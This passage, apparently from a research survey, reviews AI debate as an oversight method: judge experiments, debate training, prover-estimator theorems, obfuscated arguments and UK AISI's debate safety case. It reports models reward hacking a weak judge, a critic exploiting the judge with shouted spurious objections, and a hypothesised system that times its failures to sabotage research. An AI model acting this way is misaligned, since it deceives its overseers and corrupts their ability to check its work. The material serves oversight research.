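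The experimenters had generally claimed less than this criticism might suggest. Michael and colleagues describe their work as a stand-in for testing whether debate would help people supervise systems broadly more capable than themselves. They note that results might differ on harder questions, and that on some questions the best play by both sides might produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, which is close to the problem Barnes had found. They do claim that an opponent makes it easier to supervise an expert who may be lying, at least when the expert has read something the judge has not. The criticism does not contradict that claim, and theory could not have established it, because it depends on how people react to arguments.

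They also point out that their judges began each debate with no strong opinion about the characters in a short story. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had worried about judges who do have opinions, and later experiments have tested such judges.

### Results since 2025: judges with beliefs and judges with models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on people who started with a belief, often a false one. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose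 again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words and no secret information.

Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy made no significant difference, with accuracy at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after. The gain from debate is an important addition to the earlier evidence because it occurred without a hidden passage. But with two options to choose from, 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and a developer could hardly train a model on verdicts of that quality.

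After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a different statement on the same subject, to see whether they had changed their minds about the subject as a whole. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Reading debates helped model judges less consistently than human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. The models also started with far more correct answers than the human participants, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

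The same experiments tested juries, which several theorists had suggested as a remedy for biased judges. Giving some judges' votes more weight raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result for human judges. Panels of models did not improve significantly, whatever their size. When similar models discussed a debate with each other, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often than a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it, even if the one who was right had been more confident. More varied panels showed the opposite pattern. UK AISI's warning about judges who share biases seems to apply to models too.

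Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which a weak judge model benefits from hearing a critic. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of it agreed or disagreed and explained why. The judge saw both the problem and the solution. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic. Neither model had to defend an answer it would otherwise reject, so the design avoids understating how well consultancy works.

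The table gives the share of problems that each model could solve alone. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
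| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

In the pairs that benefited, the critic helped mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. For example, it could point to an input on which the program failed, and the judge could test that input. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also checked the solution much less often once there was a critic, and summarised its opinion instead.

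With only five pairs, the data fit several explanations. Elasky and colleagues at first found that the judge's ability did not predict which pairs would benefit. After adding a set of mathematics problems, they concluded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had expected a similar threshold for human judges, though a threshold for checking programs may differ from one for checking arguments in words.

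Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further exchanges between the proposer and the critic made no measurable difference. This is useful to developers, who could get the same result with a shorter exchange, but it doesn't fit well with the theory, in which debate's power comes from its length.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in debates on questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges were harder to fool, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. They also calculated how often oversight would succeed in a chain of models, with each one overseeing a slightly stronger one. With a gap of 400 Elo points (the scale used to rate chess players) between the weakest and strongest models, debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time and three other oversight games less than 15 per cent of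 the time. Success became rarer as the gap grew.

### Training against a judge

By 2026 researchers were also using debate for its original purpose, to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

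In the baseline, a solver, Alice, wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether it was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, a critic, Bob, attacked the solution in at most 150 words before the judge voted, and his reward was one minus Alice's. Alice and Bob were the same model with different instructions.

Without Bob, the judge's ratings kept rising while the share of correct answers reached a peak and then fell. Alice had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a failure known as reward hacking. With Bob, accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak. The best results on new problems were:

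| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. On a task with no answer key, developers could not see accuracy start to fall, so they would not know when to stop training.

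This is the strongest evidence so far that ordinary training could make debate work, a claim that Irving and colleagues presented as a hope in 2018. It also bears out one of their worries. Without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms, won almost every debate, and in early experiments made Alice's accuracy collapse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in a post about the work that even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and claimed to have found catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. They had hoped for a critic that would argue well even when it was wrong, like a determined defence lawyer with a guilty client.

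Bob does not have to be honest, because developers would use only Alice's opening answer. But a word limit that stops him from shouting may also stop him from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge in any debate training that does not restrict the players. They found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit, though letting Alice reply to Bob partly offset this.

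Other teams have found some of the same results. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues also trained a solver against a critic in 2026, and that the solver's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues simulated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and keeping the most successful. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but choosing better criticisms added little. If this holds for full training, much of the benefit may come from having any competent critic, and less from the contest between two improving opponents that the theory describes.

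In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate, in which one model splits a claim into subclaims and another gives each a probability. They matched the rewards to the theory as carefully as they could, but when they trained language models with reinforcement learning, the theory's assumptions about how the players respond to those rewards did not hold. Their result comes from reading tasks with checkable answers, and it does not rule out success with better training methods or stronger models.

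All of these debates are short. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that current models can keep up a slightly adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. In the 2018 halving game, three exchanges would leave an eighth of the argument in dispute, which is far too much for the judge to check if the argument is long. Ten exchanges would leave about a thousandth. Irving concludes that today's experiments don't yet reproduce the conditions that matter for superhuman systems, and that some known obstacles don't show up at the present scale. He suggests describing those conditions mathematically first, then looking for ways to test them.

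## Doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate, 2023 to 2025: the theorists' answer

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to work on theory. His method was to look for worst cases. A researcher proposes a way to train a model, then tries to describe a plausible model that would defeat the proposal. If there is one, the researcher changes the proposal without waiting for an experiment to show how likely the failure is. In December 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu applied this method in a report on a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined a model that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. The model may have information that a thief has put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. Training it to answer questions might produce a model that reports this information,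 or one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe. The two give the same answers in every case that people can check. The report described a possible failure for each training method it considered.

Other theorists kept working on debate and tried to fix the 2018 model. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, then all at Google DeepMind, first addressed its assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, which had hidden the problem of obfuscated arguments.

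### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may have to follow a computation for an exponential number of steps. In the 2023 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater does only a polynomial amount of work and the judge does far less, which is why they call it doubly-efficient debate. The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power.

They describe a task as a set of instructions, some of which call for human judgement. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to find the studies, discard those with clear flaws in their methods, and analyse the rest. Whether a study has a clear flaw is a matter of opinion, so that step consults an oracle, a black box that returns an answer without an explanation. The debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say, while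 the judge does so by asking a person. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so the theorem has to limit the number of those.

If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the debate could be simple. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes T steps, each honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, which is little more than doing the task once. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is. This version uses cross-examination, the rule that OpenAI's researchers had added in 2019. Without it, the judge can play the halving game, but her work then grows with the amount of memory the task needs.

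Real people disagree, so the main protocol treats each judgement as a probability. Each round deals with one step of the task:

1. Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. She might say that 75 per cent of raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. Copies of Alice and Bob that cannot see each other's choice each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point, so neither side controls the result.
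3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer for this step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. Bob either lets the step stand or stops the debate.

If Bob never objects, the judge accepts the answer Alice reaches at the end. If he stops the debate, the judge puts that one question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her 75 per cent; otherwise Bob wins.

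A dishonest debater could try to profit from very small errors. Suppose a task involves 1,000 judgements and Alice shades each of them by a tenth of a percentage point. No affordable poll would expose any single error, but together they could add up to a large error in the final answer. The theorem therefore includes a number K that measures how sensitive the task is. If no judgement moves by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may move by at most K points. If l is the length of each question to the oracle, the main theorem gives these limits:

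| | Grows no faster than |
|---|---|
| Each honest debater's work | K²T log T |
| The judge's own computation | K² + l log T |
| Human judgements | K² |

The honest side wins with a probability of at least three fifths, which repetition can raise. The number of human judgements does not depend on T, but it can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the judge would need about 20 million answers to settle one objection. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof that a computer can check, with different constants.) The theorem describes how the required work grows, but not how much work a debate would take in practice. If K is as large as the square root of T, the protocol no longer saves human judgements.

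Alice can also propose the plan herself, as long as she justifies it in steps that a person could check. Barnes and Christiano had concluded that debaters with limited computing power could establish only conclusions in the class MA, meaning those with a proof short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that when K is small, a judge can check such conclusions with a fixed amount of human judgement, but they did not show that debate could establish conclusions outside MA.

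This is also why the obfuscation problem remained. Doubly-efficient debate keeps obfuscated arguments out by requiring Alice to write down her whole argument. A liar who claims that a huge number has no factors can't write hers down, because the list of candidates is far too long. But an honest debater must also write everything down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares her to a programmer who has to document how and why every piece of the code works before the reviewer asks any questions. In the original game, she could have explained only the parts that the reviewer doubted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended by asking whether an intermediate model would let the honest side win efficiently without a complete written argument.

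### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025 the same three theorists proposed such a model, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show where he is wrong. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Alice cannot show that Bob's estimates are wrong, so she gains nothing.

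A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into a few subclaims. A rule that both sides know turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
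5. A random draw from Bob's probabilities supplies provisional answers, and the rule combines them. This tests whether his new probabilities agree with his old one.
6. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim. In the last round the judge answers the subclaim, and her answer replaces the random draw.

In each round, Alice's payoff is

w × s × (z − p).

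Here p is Bob's probability, and z is 1 if the answer, whether drawn or given by the judge, is yes and 0 if it is no. The number s is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The weight w grows each round, so that the last round, which depends on the judge, counts most. Alice also receives a small opening reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

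Suppose Alice, debating Bob, claims that a program contains no errors. The program has ten parts, exactly one of which is faulty. It failed a test, so both debaters know it contains an error, but neither can tell which part is faulty. Under the 2018 rules, Bob would have to challenge one part and would choose correctly one time in ten.

Under the new rules, he gives the whole program a 0 per cent chance of being correct and treats each part as equally likely to be the faulty one. Each part therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. These figures agree with each other, so Alice earns nothing in step 5. She then picks a part, and the judge tests it. With a weight of 1, her payoffs are:

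| The part Alice picked is | Chance | If she said "too low" | If she said "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Faulty | 10% | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

Alice breaks even on average whichever answer she gives. If she had admitted at the start that the program was faulty, she would have collected the opening payment. She therefore earns slightly more by being honest than by lying, even though Bob never found the error.

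Alice can beat Bob only if she knows something he does not. If she knew that the seventh part was faulty, she could pick it, call his 90 per cent too high and gain 0.9. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the protocol on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and a reader asked about this case. Irving replied that in the theory, both debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as if they were copies of one model. If Alice were a stronger or very different model, she could find arguments that Bob could not handle.

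### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has two parts. In both, d is the number of times the debate splits a claim, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the arguments are to errors about their subclaims.

- **Completeness:** An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful Bob is, if she can answer all her own subclaims and her argument is stable.
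- **Soundness:** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η (eta).

With ρ at 4 and two splits, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64. If she answers only half the questions correctly, she earns at most about half as much, so she gains by being right more often. A second theorem applies this to training, assuming that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply (a Stackelberg equilibrium). Under that assumption, if Alice can almost always answer her subclaims and produce stable arguments, she will give the correct answer to nearly every question. This guarantee is about averages, and the payoffs in a single debate may still favour the wrong side.

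Alice needs enough computing power to answer her subclaims. Bob needs more, and the bound on his size is proportional to

q × 2³ᵠ × n × d² / η²,

where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question. Any of the steps this formula counts may involve running Alice. With three subclaims the factor 2³ᵠ is 512, but with ten it is about a billion. The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is reasonable only when each split is small.

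The theorists prove that such a Bob exists by building him through a series of corrections. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test that uses Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, he shifts them in the direction the test reveals. After a limited number of corrections, no such test works, and he stops. Alice then cannot detect his errors, so she cannot profit from them.

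Nobody could carry out this procedure, since each correction requires knowing the true answers. The procedure proves that a Bob of limited size could constrain Alice, but not that training would produce such a Bob.

### Stable and unstable arguments

The theorem's main restriction is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim causes an error of at most ρ × ε in the probability of the main claim.

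Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and 40 out of 60 did. The majority disappears only if at least 10 of those 40 are wrong. If Bob denies the claim completely and spreads his doubts evenly, he has to give each of the 40 a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. Alice can pick any of them and show that he was 25 points off. An error of 100 points about the main claim therefore requires an error of at least 25 points about at least one study, so ρ is 4.

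The argument about the program is much less stable. Even if all ten parts are sound this time, Bob can give the whole program 0 per cent and each part 90 per cent. He is then completely wrong about the program but only 10 points off on each part. With 1,000 parts, he would be only a tenth of a point off on each, and Alice could win almost nothing by exposing him.

A mathematical proof has the same weakness, because one false step invalidates it. The halving game of 2018 has it too, because both halves of every split must be right, which makes ρ equal to 2. After 20 halvings, the payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice is less than one millionth, and the protocol saves no work compared with checking every step.

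Brown-Cohen and Irving say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. The limit on a dishonest Alice's payoff applies to every argument, stable or not. Stability matters only when she is honest, because without it she may be unable to prove Bob wrong. The protocol cannot distinguish a sound unstable argument from an unsound one, so it rejects both. Developers would notice that training had failed, because Alice's average payoff would stay below a known threshold, but they would still need another way to answer questions whose only sound arguments are unstable.

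It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. One way to build them, described in the 2025 work, is to collect independent evidence for each basic claim and take a majority vote. If three independent pieces of evidence are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. But the judge would need some reason to believe the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving left open whether people can tell.

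An unreviewed forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, works out what happens if they cannot. If all the evidence depends on one source that is wrong one time in ten, a judge who checks each piece separately will see nothing unusual, but the majority will never be right more than 90 per cent of the time.

The first version of the main theorem also contained an error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed, becoming co-authors of the July 2026 revision. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows for errors that occur together. If there is a 5 per cent chance that all 40 studies of the drug are wrong at once, the main claim fails 5 per cent of the time, well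 within the 20 per cent that a ρ of 4 permits. The revision no longer includes the majority-vote construction.

### Does this solve the obfuscation problem?

Beth Barnes, whose experiments had exposed the problem, replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post in 2025. She was impressed by the technical work and called the formal model a big accomplishment, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the theorists would change it, but the 2026 revision kept it.

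Jacob Pfau, a researcher at UK AISI, asked why she was not more persuaded and suggested two reasons. She might have already realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case the result should still change the minds of most people who knew about the problem. Or she might think that proving a small enough Bob exists is too weak a result to matter in practice.

Barnes answered that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a judge who ignores every suspicious argument avoids being fooled by liars but also rejects honest arguments. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples she and Christiano gave in 2020.

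The examples support her. Some of the honest physics arguments had about 30 steps or more, and an argument that long is unstable if every step has to hold. The protocol would stop the liar from winning but would also reject the physicist who was right. The protocol still improves on simply ignoring suspicious arguments because, unlike doubly-efficient debate, it can accept a stable argument that is too long to write out.

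Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. One is that it may seldom arise in practice. She thought it plausible that her recipe for building obfuscated arguments on any subject would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Honest debaters may also usually have a short, stable argument, although she knew of exceptions. Christiano gave the example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translated text. It may translate well but have no short argument that a particular translation is right.

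The other possibility is a protocol that can detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Debaters could find a flaw in a test for prime numbers, for example, but not in a search for factors. Such a protocol could accept long, unstable arguments that the debaters understand. Barnes noted that even this would not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge, because a model may know things that it cannot support with any argument people can follow.

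Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said that UK AISI hoped to see more experiments with people and to build datasets that test for obfuscation. He added that an argument must be compact as well as stable, and that Alice must be able to answer her own subclaims. Without the last condition, a mathematician could restate almost any problem in an algebraic form that has plenty of independent evidence, even if Alice could evaluate none of it.

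Pfau thought finding out how often stable arguments exist was a priority, and proposed a test. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge does not see, and argue about whether it uses one particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the logic won't settle the dispute. The debaters have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

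Another reader asked what happens if the judge has a consistent bias, such as a tendency to believe cheerful claims. Irving called this a big issue. Debate is a faster way to reach the result of a much longer process of human judgement, and if bias corrupts the longer process, speeding it up does not help. He was particularly concerned about using these methods to judge safety research, because people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

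### Later theorems

Later in 2026, the three theorists who had corrected the proof worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) replaced Bob's probabilities with random checks. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. If Bob can show that the argument is too unstable, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues from there, until the judge checks the last one.

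In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, she must have misreported at least 10 of the 40 studies she relies on, so a random choice finds one of them at least a quarter of the time. For other kinds of argument, Bob calculates how often to choose each subclaim so that his chance of finding a false one is at least 1/ρ. After three splits with at least a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1/64. About 300 debates, each with one human judgement, would catch it 99 per cent of the time. The full tree, with 60 subclaims at every split, would have 216,000 to check.

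This protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question and not only on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box. Stability, which began as an assumption in one proof, is therefore a limit on the whole approach. The protocol Barnes hoped for would have to use something besides people's answers to individual questions, perhaps some structure in how people reach those answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgement as one can inspect a program's code in classical interactive proofs, but they leave open other ways past the limit.

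By this stage, Bob does little arguing. He has to understand how the parts of Alice's argument fit together, but he does not need to know whether any of them is true. This raises the question of whether debate needs a second debater. Li and colleagues describe a single-prover protocol by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi (2026). It works if the computation still gives the right result when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong, or if the judgements have a special algebraic structure. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that whenever the honest opponent is efficient, a single-prover protocol can give the same guarantees as the debate.

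*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must inspect in a debate grows only logarithmically with the question's length. For a computation that a circuit of a million logic gates can perform, 23 bits are enough. This count excludes the work the debaters do to make those bits decisive.

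These theorems establish what a judge can verify when the debaters play well, but not that models can learn to play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning. Guan and Hou's training runs also support this, but only weakly, because their models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. The prover barely changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim it was defending. In a sample debate, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 per cent even though it was given the passage.

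Guan and Hou list the models' size as a limitation, and models this small might have failed to split claims sensibly however they were rewarded. Their debates were also shallow, and they did not measure obfuscation, so they did not test the protocol on the problem it was meant to solve.

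## The UK AI Security Institute's alignment agenda, 2025: theory and experiment paired by design

By 2025 researchers had proved several theorems about debate and run many experiments on it, but the results did not justify trusting any particular system. In May 2025 UK AISI's Alignment Team published a research agenda that began with this problem. The team planned to write out the full argument that a system trained by debate is safe, mark each step it could not yet support, and pay people in other fields to supply the missing proofs and measurements.

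### From a safety case to a list of problems

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It supports one broad claim with progressively narrower claims, which should ultimately rest on evidence. In a safety case sketch, some of that evidence is missing. The team wanted to turn each gap into a research problem that a specialist could work on without knowing the rest of the argument. A missing theorem might go to a complexity theorist and a missing fact about human judgement to a cognitive scientist, even if neither had worked on AI safety.

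The team thought this was necessary because researchers could not easily see how their work depended on other people's. They tended to choose problems that were attractive in theory or easy to test, and neglected others that mattered just as much. Under the agenda, the next question comes from a gap in the safety case, and answering it may take a proof, an experiment or both. UK AISI estimated that there were already enough known problems to occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

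The first sketches concern honesty. A deceptive system can hide whatever its developers most need to know. Developers could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would cause harm, and could use it for further alignment research without worrying that it was sabotaging the work. Honesty is also easier to define than most other goals. The debate theorems aim for correct answers, which is a stricter goal because an honest answer can still be wrong.

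The argument would rest on an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process meets a specification if it gets enough data, training and model capacity. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, described this as a middle way between relying on tests alone and full formal verification. No set of tests covers every situation in advance, and according to the agenda, results on current models may be too weak as evidence about later ones. Full formal verification could mean, for example, proving that a particular model will never write code with a hidden backdoor, whatever anyone asks it to do. The team thought this was probably too hard. An asymptotic guarantee is a weaker claim because it describes only a system that has finished learning. Experiments then have to show that training got that far.

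### The debate safety case

UK AISI published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* alongside the agenda. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI system for its own research. One copy of the system answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, on a task that would take a person a week or two, and then returns something like a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre. They don't ask the system about anything that involves value judgements.

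The team chose this setting to keep the stakes low, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. The company trains the system with prover-estimator debate and has to defend four claims to show that the trained system is safe.

| Claim | Left to proof | Left to measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the system to play the game well | Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium | Rewards have stopped rising, and neither debater is holding back |
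| The game rewards correct answers | A short debate gives almost the same result as examining every argument | Human judges, and the model that imitates them, make few systematic errors |
| The system's behaviour holds in deployment | Continued training keeps the error rate within a limit | The company really does retrain the system often enough |
| Being right most of the time is enough | The error rate allows too few bad actions to cause a disaster | Experts have estimated how many bad actions a disaster would take |

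Neither column covers the hardest part of the first claim. A proof can show that a good equilibrium exists, and flat reward curves can show that training has settled, but neither shows that training settled at that equilibrium. UK AISI had only weak evidence on this point. Equilibria are quick to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate in ordinary language is too large for that. Training might also be slow because a model that has learned something from thousands of examples may struggle to turn it into a step-by-step argument.

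For the second claim, nobody has the right answers to check the system's answers against. The sketch therefore introduces an imaginary process, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks human judges about the end of every branch. M would be far too large to run in practice. Theorists have to prove that a debate gives nearly the same answer as M, and other evidence has to show that M's answers are true.

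M can go wrong even if every judge answers correctly, because a debater might define a term differently in different subclaims, as the liar did in OpenAI's iceberg debates. Prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, the rule that prevented this. UK AISI hoped a later protocol would combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

The third claim concerns deployment, when a model may start to behave differently. The company therefore continues the debate training for as long as the model is in use. Every answer and action is debated, and the system keeps learning from the results.

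The fourth claim depends on arithmetic. Suppose each run in the data centre involves 200 actions, 1 per cent of actions are bad, and sabotaging a research paper would take ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, about one run in 25,000 will contain ten or more. But an average of 1 per cent is also consistent with a system that behaves perfectly in four runs out of five and takes ten bad actions in the fifth. UK AISI describes the worst case for safety as a capable system that controls when its failures happen.

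The sketch has two defences against it. First, the company resets the data centre, which makes it harder for one run to coordinate with another, though the team admits that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. Second, a version of the model trained as a checker debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The argument applies only when the stakes are low, and UK AISI concluded that it "isn't that strong with current techniques".

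### Testing assumptions instead of answers

UK AISI describes three kinds of experiment that could support such a case. The first is sandwiching, which needs tasks that somebody can check. The team warns that these tasks may be unusually easy to supervise.

The second kind uses theory to avoid this problem. Researchers prove that a method works if certain assumptions hold, then test those assumptions. To test stability, for example, they could alter each judgement in a debate slightly and record how often the verdict changes. Because they would compare verdicts only with each other, they could use questions that nobody can answer.

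The agenda pairs theory with experiment mainly because a stable verdict is evidence of a correct one only given the theorem, and researchers need the measurement to know whether the theorem applies. The measurement comes from today's debaters, and stronger ones might choose different arguments, so researchers would have to repeat the test as models improve.

In the third kind, one team gives a model bad goals, using any training data and methods it likes within a limit on computing power. Another team then applies the alignment method without knowing what the first team did, and the researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. They call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed to study a disease. The design shows how well a method works on a model with hidden bad goals, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour the first team thought of.

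### Obfuscated arguments

UK AISI's sketch left a gap for a proof that debate can avoid obfuscated arguments, and the proof for prover-estimator debate filled it a month later. But that proof assumes stability, which the sketch treats as a separate claim and left unsupported.

UK AISI suggested several ways for theorists to approach the problem. Engineers can build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by adding error correction, and a similar theorem might show how to make an unstable argument in ordinary language stable. Another approach is to treat accidental and deliberate mistakes differently. Most arguments have at least one unstable step, such as restating the question at the start, where a mistake ruins everything that follows. The proof unrealistically assumes that both debaters already know the right version of such steps. But an accidental mistake probably does less harm than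 one a debater chooses for its effect, so a protocol that only had to prevent deliberate mistakes might need less stability.

Theorists could also aim for honesty instead of correctness. UK AISI tentatively suggested calling a system's answers honest if no simple test available to the system could tell the correct ones from the wrong ones much better than chance. Debate would then return the model's best guess on questions where certainty is impossible.

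UK AISI also gave experimenters a matching list of problems. It wanted a dataset that would show whether obfuscated arguments arise when AI systems debate, and measurements of stability with both people and models. Its *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposed testing one of the newer probabilistic protocols on existing language models, because earlier experiments had used simpler ones. Its *Cognitive Science* (2025) proposed having people play prover-estimator debate as well, and testing whether cross-examination helps human judges as much as Barnes and Christiano had hoped.

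The theorists have made more progress so far. In its list, UK AISI asked for a better definition of stability, and the corrected proof of July 2026 contains a new one. Li and colleagues then proved a limit that rules out some of the ways UK AISI hoped to relax the assumption.

Guan and Hou's training runs are a first attempt to apply prover-estimator debate to language models. The agenda also asked researchers to try the protocol with human players, measure its stability directly, and test for obfuscated arguments in a particular way. None of the experiments described in earlier sections did any of these, though other researchers may have.

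### Systematic human error

Judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but systematic ones, such as lay readers' tendency to miss an indemnity in a supply contract, will not. The sketch depends on human error staying below some limit, and nobody knows what that limit should be.

In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposed a weaker assumption than that judges are always right. If questions x come from a distribution μ (mu), and ε (epsilon) is a small number, then

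P(the human answer to x is wrong) ≤ ε.

The assumption is that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. To make debate safe under this assumption, Irving added a rule that lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, replace the human answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument survives every set of replacements Bob could make.

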